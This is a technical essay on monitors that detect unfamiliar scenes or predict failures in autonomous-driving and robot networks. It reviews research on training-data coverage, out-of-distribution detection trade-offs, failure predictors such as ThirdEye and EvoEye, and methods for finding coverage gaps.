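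A full list of the pretraining data would help, but it wouldn't be enough to determine what the network can handle. Fang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can erode abilities a model gained in pretraining. For example, a car's network might learn about snow from a supplier's images, then lose much of that knowledge when the developer fine-tunes it on dry roads. A monitor with access to all the data would then wrongly treat snow as familiar.

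Monitors that take their embeddings from a separate image network also depend on that network's pretraining data. If that data includes the test images, the test isn't fair. Keser and colleagues chose their four networks partly because they found no such overlap.

### Training a network to ignore differences

Developers teach a driving network to treat white and pink vans alike by varying the colour, light and background in the training data while keeping the correct path the same. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) similarly trained robots to ignore changes in viewpoint, lighting and distracting objects. Their success rate under changed viewpoints rose from 27% with 100 training environments to 43% with 10,000. The paper didn't test a monitor, but one that used embeddings from the robots' network might well be worse at detecting a camera that had been knocked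 out of place.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ be the average inputs of the *k* classes that a linear classifier learns to separate. The "semantic difference space" consists of all the directions in which these averages differ:

*S* = span(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂, …, *μ*ₖ₋₁ − *μ*ₖ).

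Under mild assumptions, training provably reduces the classifier's weights to zero in every direction outside *S*. If cars and pedestrians differ in shape but have the same average brightness, the trained classifier ignores brightness. A monitor that uses only the classifier's output then can't detect a change in brightness, however large.

For networks that aren't linear, they derive a limit on how strongly the output *f* can react to an irrelevant input *c*:

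|∂*f*/∂*c*| ≤ 4*ε* / (*p* *P* *κ* *w*²).

Here *ε* is the training loss, *w* is the width of the range over which *c* varies, *p* is the lowest density of the data in that range, *P* is the probability of the region of inputs considered, and *κ* is a constant. The limit falls towards zero as the loss does, and it also falls as the data become more varied. If brightness is spread evenly over its range, doubling the range halves *p* and quadruples *w*², so the limit halves. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that the network reacts equally strongly throughout the region, which won't be true of real camera images and networks. The proof also covers only the network's output, and earlier layers may still respond to brightness.

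The conflict works in the other direction too. Some developers improve detection by showing a classifier examples of unfamiliar objects and training it to be unsure about them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that some of the best methods of this kind lost about 15% accuracy on familiar objects after slight noise was added to the images. Their explanation is a lower limit on the classifier's error on noisy images:

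error ≥ *C* − √(2(*L* − ln *K*)) − 2*d*.

*K* is the number of classes, *C* is a constant, and *d* measures how much noisy familiar images differ from unfamiliar ones. *L* is the detection loss, which reaches its minimum, ln *K*, when the classifier assigns every class equal probability for unfamiliar objects. As *L* approaches ln *K*, the square-root term approaches zero and the lower limit on the error rises. A classifier that learns to make low-confidence predictions for unfamiliar objects therefore also makes them for a familiar object in the rain, if it represents the two similarly. If it represents them very differently, *d* is large and the limit barely constrains the error.

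Zhang and colleagues think this trade-off is avoidable. They separate the uncertainty that signals an unknown object from the overall uncertainty of the prediction, and report that their method matched the best detectors without losing accuracy under noise. They tested image classifiers, so the same separation may not work in a network that plans a path.

The way developers train a network affects detection even when the data stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different training methods, and tested 21 detectors on each. Among classifiers no more accurate than the standard model (76.19%), those with higher accuracy tended to have better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate classifiers, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

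That second correlation is too weak to support a general rule, but some combinations did perform worse. Training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images, squeezed the embeddings together, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Detectors that relied on the output or on particular activation patterns got worse the most, while those that used distances or broader statistics were more stable. The pairing of detector and classifier explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone. An engineer who changes the training method should therefore test the monitor again, even if the driving has improved.

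### The 2021 ImageNet experiment

The best-known evidence that broad training data make detection harder comes from Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*. They randomly picked between 50 and 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took 700 training images from each. The unfamiliar test images showed plants, natural scenes and textures outside the ImageNet classes. They used the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, as a simple OOD score.

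At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this score missed 21.02% of the unfamiliar plants in the iNaturalist test set when there were 50 classes, and 63.36% when there were 1,000. The average miss rate over all four test sets rose from 17.34% to 76.94%.

One likely reason is that familiar images also get lower confidence when there are many similar classes. A classifier with a single dog class can give a terrier 99% confidence, while one with a hundred breeds may give 45% to one terrier breed and 40% to another. Engineers then have to lower the confidence threshold to keep accepting familiar images, so the system also accepts more unfamiliar ones.

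Huang and Li's own method, MOS, sorts the classes into eight groups, such as animals and artefacts, and adds an "others" option to each. It treats an image as unfamiliar if the probability of "others" is high in every group. On iNaturalist, MOS lost 4.76 points when the number of classes rose from 50 to 1,000, while the confidence score lost 42.34.

Grouping didn't solve the problem completely. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and Li kept the total at 35,000 images as they added classes, so the number of images per class fell from 700 to 35. On Places, a test set of scenes, the share missed by the confidence score rose from 14.45% to 88.02%, and even the grouped method became 38.73 points worse. This version doesn't separate the effect of having more classes from the effect of having fewer examples of each.

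Classes are an imperfect stand-in for driving diversity. Adding a class gives a classifier another possible answer, but adding a city gives a driving network new scenes while its output is still a path. A score based on confidence in a label has no direct equivalent for such a network. The test images were also much further from the training data than most unfamiliar driving scenes would be. Huang and Li used networks already trained on all of ImageNet, so even their 50-class detector relied on features learned from 1,000 classes. The experiment shows how a confidence score changes as classes are added, but it didn't test how training on a wider range of scenes affects embeddings.

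More classes can even make some differences easier to detect. In the theory by Long and colleagues, *k* classes give a semantic difference space of at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so a classifier with two classes may need to detect only one difference, while one with 1,000 classes may need to detect 999. Training on many dog breeds, for instance, makes a network sensitive to the features that would distinguish a new breed.

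For driving, this suggests that the effect of variety in the training data depends on whether it changes the correct path. The network learns to ignore colour when it is trained on vans in new colours. If the data include a city where cyclists may ride against the traffic, it learns to look in both directions, and its embeddings keep a difference that might otherwise have disappeared.

### What more data improves

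These difficulties are not a reason to train on less data. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) trained driving networks on one, two or three sets of conditions. Training on two sets instead of one raised accuracy in a difficult urban test condition from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it in the original conditions from 100% to 98.3%. Accuracy also fell slightly in some other test conditions. For a car that will drive in cities, the gain outweighs these losses.

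Variety in training data helps more than size alone. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) trained 21 navigation policies for a robot and varied the number of recording locations separately from the amount of data. New locations generally helped even when the total amount of data stayed the same, whereas more data from the same locations had almost no effect on success in unknown places. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) finds that variety in environments and objects is crucial, while other kinds may be less important or even confusing. Ten million clips from two cities can therefore bring most of the drawbacks of a large reference set while filling few gaps in coverage.

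Better pretraining can also improve the monitor itself. Keser and colleagues compared two image networks of the same type, one trained only on ImageNet and the other, Grounding DINO, trained on more varied data and tasks. With the same density model, the ImageNet network missed 53% of the objects that an image generator had inserted into street scenes, while Grounding DINO missed 2%. Huang and Li also found that detection generally improved with larger pretrained networks.

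The newest network isn't always the best one for a monitor. In the tests by Keser and colleagues, monitors that used a normalizing flow with two versions of DINOv2 missed 54% and 70% of images with dense synthetic fog. With two versions of its predecessor, DINO, they missed 9% and 34%. DINOv2 may have learned to recognize scenes despite fog, and therefore give foggy and clear streets similar embeddings. This comparison can't confirm that explanation, because the networks differ in other ways too.

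More variety also helps when it is in the examples of unfamiliar things. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) blended images from outside the familiar classes to make them more varied, and trained detectors on them. The share of unfamiliar images missed fell by 24.4% and 43.8%, relative to earlier methods, on two standard image datasets. This is consistent with the ImageNet experiment because the added variety was in the unfamiliar images, not the familiar ones. The method belongs to the family in which Zhang and colleagues found a loss of accuracy under noise.

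No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of training-set size or variety on a monitor for driving or robots. The driving and navigation studies varied the data but measured only how well the system performed. Keser and colleagues measured detection but didn't vary the size of their reference set, which came mostly from one collection of street scenes. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues write in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) that density-based detectors memorise the distribution of the training tasks, but they didn't test whether this gets worse with more tasks.

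A simple test could show whether a broader reference set or a more broadly trained network makes detection worse. Engineers could train the same driving network once on clips from one city and once on an equal number of clips from eight cities. They could then give each network two monitors, one with a one-city reference set and one with an eight-city set, and test all four monitors on the same unfamiliar conditions, found in none of the cities. If the broader reference set made detection worse, a local set might fix it. If the more broadly trained network did, engineers would need embeddings from another source.

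### Ways to keep the comparison useful

Engineers can give each condition its own reference set. In the two-city example, a car in city A would compare the scene at 4 with city A's data only and find it four standard deviations from the mean, as it did at the start. Separate sets would also help detect the car on the wrong side of the road in Paris, since London scenes would no longer count as neighbours.

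The monitor then has to determine which condition applies. A map and a clock can reliably give it the city and the time of day, but to recognise snow it may need the same camera whose images are in doubt. Alternatively, it could compare the scene with every reference set and accept it if it fits any of them. This avoids having to choose a condition, but the monitor would accept the wrong-way driver in Paris because the scene fits the London reference set.

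Dividing the data into too many groups can undo the benefit. Huang and Li tested their method with different numbers of groups, using all 1,000 classes. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images the method missed, compared with 77% for the plain confidence score.

| Number of groups | Groups based on meaning | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 66% |
| 8 | 40% | 68% |
| 85 | 56% | 71% |
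| 789 | 81% | 81% |

The best result came from a few meaningful groups. The right number for driving could be quite different, but a developer who splits the data by city, weather, hour and road type at once will also end up with very few clips per group. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, which has 524,800 separate values for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Fifty clips of closed crossings are too few to produce an invertible matrix, so the crossings would have to share one with other conditions.

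Separate thresholds need held-out data too. The snow record in the earlier example has 1,500 real clips from only 31 trips. Even if engineers hold out every trip for calibration and treat each as one independent example, they can't guarantee a false alarm rate below about 3% per trip.

A local threshold doesn't require named conditions. The monitor divides the scene's distance to its neighbours by the typical distance among those neighbours. A closed crossing at a distance of 5, whose neighbours are also about 5 apart, gets a ratio of 1. The ladder scene at 3, among motorway scenes that are about 1 apart, gets a ratio of 3. This stops the constant alarms at crossings while still catching the ladder. The risk is that the threshold is loosest where the training data are sparsest, which is where the network may have learned least. A handful of widely scattered overexposed frames could make the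 monitor accept almost anything near them. Engineers should therefore check whether the car drives well in a sparse condition before they relax its threshold.

A smaller reference set for each deployment needs the least storage. If the car carries 100,000 embeddings from the city where it operates, they take up about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 41. The monitor also becomes more sensitive to things that are unusual in that city. However, it will raise an alarm on the first snowy day even if the network has trained on thousands of snowy streets elsewhere, because what is unusual for the city is only partly the same as what is unfamiliar to the network. The set also needs regular updates, because roadworks and new vehicles will otherwise trigger more and more alarms.

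A developer could compare live scenes with both a small local set and a compressed version of the full training set. The car might only save the clip if a scene is unusual for the city but familiar from the full set, and slow down if the scene matches neither. This would work well for the snow but poorly for the wrong-way driver in Paris, who would look familiar because the training data includes traffic in London. More reference data would not fix this, because the car needs a rule about which side of the road to expect traffic on.

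## Testing whether an unfamiliar scene predicts bad driving

A monitor that compares live scenes with the training data improves safety only if the car tends to drive worse in the scenes the monitor flags. To test this, engineers first need to define bad driving, for example as a collision, leaving the road, or a safety driver having to take over. They can then run the car through many scenes and record whether the monitor flagged each one and how the car drove.

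| Scene | Driving | Example | For the monitor | For the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Good | An ordinary left turn | Rightly raises no alarm | No action needed |
| Familiar | Bad | A left turn that misjudges the gap in front of a motorcycle | Misses the failure | More similar clips may not help; check the labels, sensors and network |
| Unfamiliar | Good | The van in pink advertising | Raises a needless alarm | Low priority |
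| Unfamiliar | Bad | A closed level crossing that the car fails to stop for | Raises a useful alarm | A gap to fill first |

Suppose the monitor flags 500 of 10,000 scenes, and the car drives badly in 30 of the flagged scenes (6%) and 95 of the other 9,500 (1%). The car is then six times as likely to drive badly in a flagged scene, so unfamiliarity and bad driving are linked. But the monitor misses 95 of the 125 failures, and 470 of its 500 alarms are needless. Dario and colleagues found almost no such link in their runway test.

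### Judging monitors by wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should test whether monitors detect the network's errors, instead of whether they detect novel inputs. They call detecting these errors out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike the usual novelty test, this test depends on the network as well as the data.

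Their experiments used three public image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new kinds of image, three contained the original test images with the brightness changed or with blur or pixelation added, and three contained images that an attacker had altered to cause errors. Testing every pairing on two network designs gave 54 test cases.

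They first simulated a perfect novelty detector by using their knowledge of which set each image came from. Even when the unfamiliar images were of new kinds, it caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case. It did worse on the altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

Those results depend on how common new kinds of images are. One of the networks got 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right. If half of all images were of new kinds, and the network got all of those wrong, a perfect novelty detector would miss about 6% of the errors. If only one image in 100 were new, which is probably closer to the situation in driving, the detector would miss 86% of the errors, because most of them would be on familiar images.

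Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. One used the Mahalanobis distance, four used the classifier's output scores, and one, Outside-the-Box, checked whether an embedding lay within boxes drawn around the training embeddings. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but this lead did not appear in the novelty test. The benefit of ReAct, a technique that limits unusually high internal values, was also clearest when the team judged monitors by errors. They concluded that novelty tests can't reliably identify the best monitor for detecting errors, and that error tests should include unfamiliar inputs.

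One weakness of the comparison is that five of the monitors used thresholds optimised for F1, which requires labelled examples of what the monitor should flag. The monitor that catches the most errors isn't necessarily the best, because one that rejects everything would catch them all.

Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% across the 54 cases, while precision stayed at about 68%. One network, for example, had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A driving company could likewise build the monitor's reference set without the clips that its network handles badly.

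### When distance from training is still useful

Nobody knows the correct path while the car is choosing one, so a live monitor can't check for errors directly. It needs a signal that it can compute immediately, such as distance from the training data. Guérin and colleagues say that most OOD detectors can serve as error detectors without modification, and object only to judging them by how well they detect novelty. Distance is therefore a usable proxy for error if engineers have measured how often this particular system drives badly at different distances, and repeat the measurement after retraining.

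In some cases the link between unfamiliar input and poor performance is strong. Raising the brightness of CIFAR-10 images by factors of 2, 3 and 4 lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. An engineer could plot such results as a curve and set the threshold where accuracy reaches the lowest acceptable level.

Other changes are equally easy to detect but carry very different risks. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a simulated robot arm 1,400 times under seven kinds of change, and it failed 649 times. It failed in 27.5% of runs when the objects had a new layout and in 77.5% when the camera had moved. Their OOD detector flagged 1,184 of the runs. The published counts imply that 51% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 21% of the others, so a flag was some evidence of failure. But checking only the flagged runs for failures would have missed 45 of the 649.

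They also trained a predictor on the robot's movements and internal signals. Its AUROC for failure was 68.5% after 10 actions and 85.0% after 60, so watching the robot act helped considerably, but a car may not have that much time. At action 60, the predictor wrongly flagged 12.5% of the runs that later succeeded, but 50.7% of those runs had triggered at least one alarm by then. The 50.7% figure matters more for a car that reacts to its first alarm.

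In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example of harmless novelty. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion was very unlikely given the training data.

They therefore propose predicting the safety margin directly. For the cart, this is the smallest distance to the permitted limits of angle and position over the next 20 steps. The monitor gives a range for the margin and can check it shortly afterwards, when the true value is known. It then adjusts the share of misses it allows:

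*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ).

Here *δ* is the target share of misses, *γ* sets the speed of adjustment, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers *δ*ₜ, which widens the next range. In the long run the share of misses approaches the target, even on unfamiliar data, but this guarantees nothing about any single moment. The method can learn from some errors during operation, but it assumes perfect knowledge of the surroundings.

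### Predicting crashes and road departures

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a monitor could predict the failures of a small network that steered a simulated car from camera images. The monitor computes an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering. One of its best versions raises an alarm when the map changes unusually fast. The baseline, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the camera image.

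The test contained 349 failures in which the car left the road. About a third followed changes in weather or light. The rest happened in familiar scenes, in ordinary sunshine, after the team had replaced the network with deliberately faulty versions. ThirdEye predicted 98% of all failures three seconds ahead, and SelfOracle predicted 75%. For the faulty networks alone, the figures were 100% and 54%. Looking inside the driving network clearly worked better, although more than half of ThirdEye's alarms were false. The network also only steered, at a constant 30 mph, which is much easier than driving in traffic.

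*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor on a more complete system, Baidu's Apollo driving software, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads five frames, or a quarter of a second, of messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The monitor's neural network is small, with about 25,000 parameters, and takes 2.5 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor. To monitor an end-to-end driving network that doesn't produce such messages, engineers would have to find other signals.

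The tests covered vehicles cutting in on a highway and an intersection where the car had to cross other traffic. The three baselines were time to collision; Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances; and an autoencoder trained on the same messages from collision-free driving. The autoencoder measures how far a scene is from its training data. The table shows the share of frames within three seconds of a collision that each monitor caught, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

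| Monitor | Highway: caught | Highway: AUROC | Intersection: caught | Intersection: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 56% | 35% | 86% |
| RSS | 0% | 60% | 2% | 51% |
| Autoencoder | 11% | 58% | 23% | 71% |
| EvoEye, initial version | 49% | 77% | 65% | 92% |
| EvoEye, after self-improvement | 56% | 80% | 75% | 94% |

At the intersection, the initial version warned of 98 of the 99 collisions, with a median warning time of 2.8 seconds. The time-to-collision measure warned of all 99, but only 1.1 seconds ahead. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so it could stop within 2.8 seconds but not within 1.1.

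False alarms make the results for whole drives look less impressive. On the highway, EvoEye warned of all 25 collisions, but its precision of 37.3% implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives without a collision. At the intersection, it raised an alarm in 26 of the 33 collision-free drives. A monitor that raised an alarm in every drive would also have caught every collision. The median highway warning came 4.2 seconds before impact, outside the three-second window the network was trained to predict. Some of those warnings may have been early signs of danger, but others were probably false alarms in drives that happened to end in a collision.

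EvoEye's method of choosing new simulations is more convincing. Cheng and colleagues score each past simulation by the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, which is 1 for frames shortly before a collision and 0 for the rest. The program picks a past simulation at random and checks the scores of similar ones. If those scores are high or vary a lot, it is more likely to run a slightly changed version of the one it picked. Otherwise it tends to run a new random one. It retrains the monitor after every 20 simulations.

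After six hours of this, the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe frames it had originally missed on the highway and 48% of those at the intersection. After six hours of random simulations, it caught 14% and 39%, and after a search for collisions, 13% and 30%. On the highway, the random simulations lowered the share of all unsafe frames caught from 49% to 43%. Developers should therefore collect examples of the monitor's own mistakes, rather than just more driving or more crashes.

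### Checking the plan against the stated manoeuvre

Some vision-language-action models describe the next manoeuvre in text before they output a path. A monitor can check whether the two match without any record of the training data. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, using 150 plans from a simulator. A separate AI model judged whether each planned path matched the stated manoeuvre.

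The judge needs lane positions. In one case, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding lane positions raised the F1 score for detecting mismatches from 0.61 to 0.82.

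The stated reasoning was itself often wrong. People reviewed all 150 explanations and rejected 50, mostly because they described something that the camera images didn't support. Yu and colleagues tested the monitor only on the other 100 plans, which people had sorted as follows:

| | Unsafe plan | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Path doesn't match the stated manoeuvre | 7 | 19 |
| Path matches the stated manoeuvre | 2 | 72 |

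A mismatch was a useful warning, since 27% of mismatched plans were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. The Opus version of the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. An adapted version of SelfOracle flagged 3 unsafe plans and 16 safe ones, and a two-second following-distance rule flagged 4 unsafe plans and 33 safe ones.

The monitor caught 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, but with so few plans, that result is consistent with a true detection rate from 40% to 97%. It flagged 7 of another 15 unsafe plans, which the team picked by hand. The 50 plans that people had removed for bad reasoning included 8 more unsafe ones, and nobody would be there to remove such plans in a car on the road.

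Speed is also a problem. The model plans ten times a second, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the second-best judge, took 3.75 seconds to judge each plan. The paper gives no time for Opus. The fastest judge took 0.10 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans.

### Which failures each monitor can catch

| Monitor | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Failures in unusual scenes, including kinds that nobody predicted | Failures in familiar scenes |
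| Trained on failures | Known patterns of failure, even in familiar scenes | Kinds of failure missing from its own training data |
| Stated manoeuvre against path | Paths that contradict the explanation | Paths that follow a wrong explanation |
| Time to collision | Detected objects on a collision course | Objects that perception misses, and complex conflicts |

If Alpamayo misclassified a red light as green, generated text saying it would continue, and then did so, the consistency check would not detect the error. Measuring the scene's distance from the training data might not detect it either, because red lights are common in that data.

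A monitor trained on failures has coverage gaps too. EvoEye learned from collisions in two kinds of traffic, neither of which included a closed level crossing, so it might give a low risk score as the car approached the barrier. Its self-improvement would not fix this, because it searches only within the scenarios that engineers have set up. Such a monitor needs its own coverage record of the failures and near misses it learned from. Engineers could also measure how far the live scene is from those data and give a low risk score less weight when the distance is large.

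### A test protocol

A test that follows from these experiments has seven steps:

1. Define failure before the test, preferably in several ways, such as collisions, near misses and leaving the lane. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a monitor's performance can change substantially with the definition.
2. Keep whole cities and conditions out of the training data for both the car and the monitor. Zhu and colleagues did something similar by training their predictor on nine tasks, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this for every task. Include new trips from familiar cities too, because failures also happen in familiar scenes.
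3. Set the threshold on separate drives and report the false alarm rate that it gives in the test. EvoEye's highway thresholds were meant to give rates of 5% and 1%, but the published results imply about 7% and 1.9%.
4. Compare the monitor with a combination of simple signals, such as the car's speed and planned path.
5. Let the alarm trigger the real fallback in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next.
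6. Report how long before each failure the warning came, and how many false alarms there were per hour.
7. Give separate results for each city, condition and manoeuvre.

The comparison in step 4 can change the conclusion. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors* tested VAD, an end-to-end driving network, and found that its embeddings predicted failures better than either the car's motion or its planned path alone. But those two simple signals together did substantially better than the embeddings. Engineers should also test the simple signals with and without the embeddings on the same scenes, to see whether the embeddings add anything new.

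Closed-loop runs are necessary because a correct alarm doesn't always prevent a crash. In the tests of ThirdEye, EvoEye and the Alpamayo monitor, the alarms had no effect on the driving. Engineers should run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and count the collisions that the fallback prevents and causes. Simulator results can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues note that the simulator's images develop visible flaws when the car leaves the recorded route, which may help an autoencoder detect bad driving in simulation but wouldn't occur on the road.

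Measurements of warning time should include only alarms that leave enough time for the planned response. If the fallback needs three seconds, a warning two seconds before impact should count as a miss, even if it reduces the speed of the collision.

Separate results for each manoeuvre are important because a monitor can have a high overall AUROC without being useful. Suppose a car makes 1,000 turns and fails in 200 of them, and drives 9,000 straight sections and fails in 90. A monitor that only recognises turns would reach an AUROC of 80%, although it can't tell a good turn from a bad one. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors* found this problem in VAD, where one measure of failure gave a high overall AUROC mainly because failures were much more common in some manoeuvres than others.

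Each condition also needs enough failures. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures in a condition, the monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 independent failures. No company should collect 59 crashes at level crossings on public roads, so most of these failures will have to come from simulation, with a smaller set of real near misses to check that the simulator is realistic.

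## Finding the gaps in coverage

A car that drives badly at closed level crossings may never have trained on one, or it may have trained on hundreds with the wrong labels. Engineers therefore have to find the conditions that the training data may lack, and then work out what is wrong in each case before choosing a remedy. They can search for candidates in this order:

1. List the conditions that the ODD requires and look for empty cells in the coverage record.
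2. Compare the training set with another dataset or with fleet logs.
3. Pick out operating scenes that have no close neighbour in the training data, and cluster them.
4. Review the moments when a safety driver took over, the car asked for remote help, or a system running silently disagreed with the driver.

A list finds only conditions that somebody thought to name, while takeovers reveal only problems that somebody noticed, so neither can replace the other.

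### Starting from a list

A map can supply part of the list. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) planned recordings for automated trucks and trams around Darmstadt in Germany. They queried OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, for everything within 10 km of the city centre. They found 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings among 19,981 road segments. They also checked the GPS tracks of two public datasets against the same map. The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, had four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, from Bavaria, had ten. They plan to record at the places they need, compare the new recordings with the list, and repeat until coverage is adequate, but they give no number for adequate coverage.

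A GPS track shows only that a vehicle passed near a roundabout. The roundabout may have been empty at the time, so someone still has to look at the clips. Kroth and colleagues acknowledge that recording teams can't plan for roadworks or the behaviour of other road users, and can plan only partly for weather. A closed level crossing is easier to plan for, because the map shows where it is and a timetable shows roughly when the barriers will be down.

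Lists are also incomplete. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an article on automated vehicles, describes a system whose fair-weather training data included nobody in a yellow raincoat, so it learned to classify anything yellow as a road sign. Few people would have listed yellow raincoats. The article adds that a gap can be a new combination of ordinary features, which is why engineers count combinations as well as single attributes.

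An empty cell may also be a mistake in the record. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes between whether driving data cover the ODD and whether the scenarios extracted from those data cover the data. If engineers extracted only clips with hard braking, a crossing where the car rolled gently to a stop would be in the recordings but not in the record. Searching the recordings for missing scenarios is cheaper than sending out a car. *SMc2f* (2026) describes a way to search driving logs using a written description, which would suit this job.

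### Comparing scenes as graphs

To compare two datasets, engineers need to describe their scenes in the same form. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) turn each scene into a graph. Each road user is a node that stores its type, speed and lane, whether it is at an intersection, and whether it has just changed lanes. An edge between two road users records how far apart they are along the road and whether one follows the other or they travel in neighbouring lanes or in opposite directions.

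The program looks for leading and following vehicles up to 100 metres apart, and for neighbours up to 50 metres apart. It adds the relations between leading and following vehicles first, and leaves out any edge that a short chain of existing edges already implies. For example, when three cars drive in a row, it adds no edge between the first and the third. This keeps the graphs small enough to search.

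Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 small graphs by hand for typical traffic patterns. A standard algorithm checks whether a scene contains each pattern, whatever other traffic is around. They compared 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset from six US cities, with 2,050 scenes that they generated in the CARLA simulator.

| Pattern | Argoverse scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection, four road users | 8.2% | 0.3% |
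| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three road users | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

In a cut-out, a vehicle moves out of the lane it shares with the vehicle behind it. The 0.3% is about six CARLA scenes, so the pattern is present but very rare.

A pattern can be common and still have gaps. Mühlenstädt and Bause call a speed range a hole if its density is at least 0.5% in Argoverse and CARLA's density is less than 15% of Argoverse's. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, CARLA had a hole at 12–15 m/s (43–54 km/h) in the speeds of the vehicle alongside. They also report that following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of Argoverse scenes and 1.8% of CARLA scenes, but this is hard to interpret because overtaking isn't one of their 18 patterns.

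The differences come from one traffic script, and other settings would have produced other gaps, so they are weak evidence about CARLA itself. The method should work equally well for comparing training data with fleet logs. But the patterns matched only 62% of road users, which suggests the list of patterns needs extending too. The graphs also omit weather, light and barriers, so a queue at a closed level crossing would look like any other queue.

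Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to turn graphs into embeddings, which would let engineers look for regions of the embedding space with many Argoverse scenes and no CARLA scenes. They illustrate this with plots and matched pairs of scenes, but don't report whether the embeddings would also reveal the gaps they found using the patterns.

### Distances between whole datasets

Bergler, Tavakoli-Kolagari and Lundqvist (2024), in *Identifying Underrepresented Driving Scenarios in Training Datasets with SafeML Robustness Monitoring*, took a coarser approach. They created eight datasets in CARLA on similar routes, with good light, impaired light, alternative routes and a power cut, and measured the distance between each pair in six ways, including the Wasserstein and Anderson-Darling distances that SafeML uses. They expected a large distance between ideal conditions and a street with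 failed lights, and wanted to know whether a milder deterioration would also increase the distance measurably. They conclude that normalising the distances lets engineers compare them precisely and set meaningful thresholds.

Eight datasets give only 28 pairs, all from the same simulator, so a threshold chosen this way needs testing on real roads. From a large distance, a developer could learn that unlit streets differ from the training data, but not which scenes to collect. Rare conditions would probably barely affect the distance, as with the other whole-dataset measures.

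Other people's recordings can reveal driving conditions that a developer's own fleet never encounters. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, counted 647 papers since 2012 that introduced real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries. Researchers rarely cite most of them. The team ran the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings from India and from bad weather in Northern Europe, where it misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. The paper reports selected examples and no failure rate, and unfamiliar cameras may have caused some of the errors.

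### Clustering scenes without close neighbours

To find kinds of scenes that nobody listed, engineers can measure the distance from each fleet scene's embedding to its nearest training embeddings, and keep the scenes that are further away than, say, 99% of held-out training scenes. A thousand such scenes might represent only a dozen conditions, plus some noise, so clustering and naming them, as with the training clips earlier, saves a lot of work.

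A cluster's name is a guess until someone tests it. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a procedure that includes this step. A statistical test picks out scenes that a model of the sensor's performance doesn't explain, and experts suggest conditions that might be responsible. The team then adds those conditions to the model and tests it again. If the model still doesn't explain the scenes, the experts probably named the wrong conditions.

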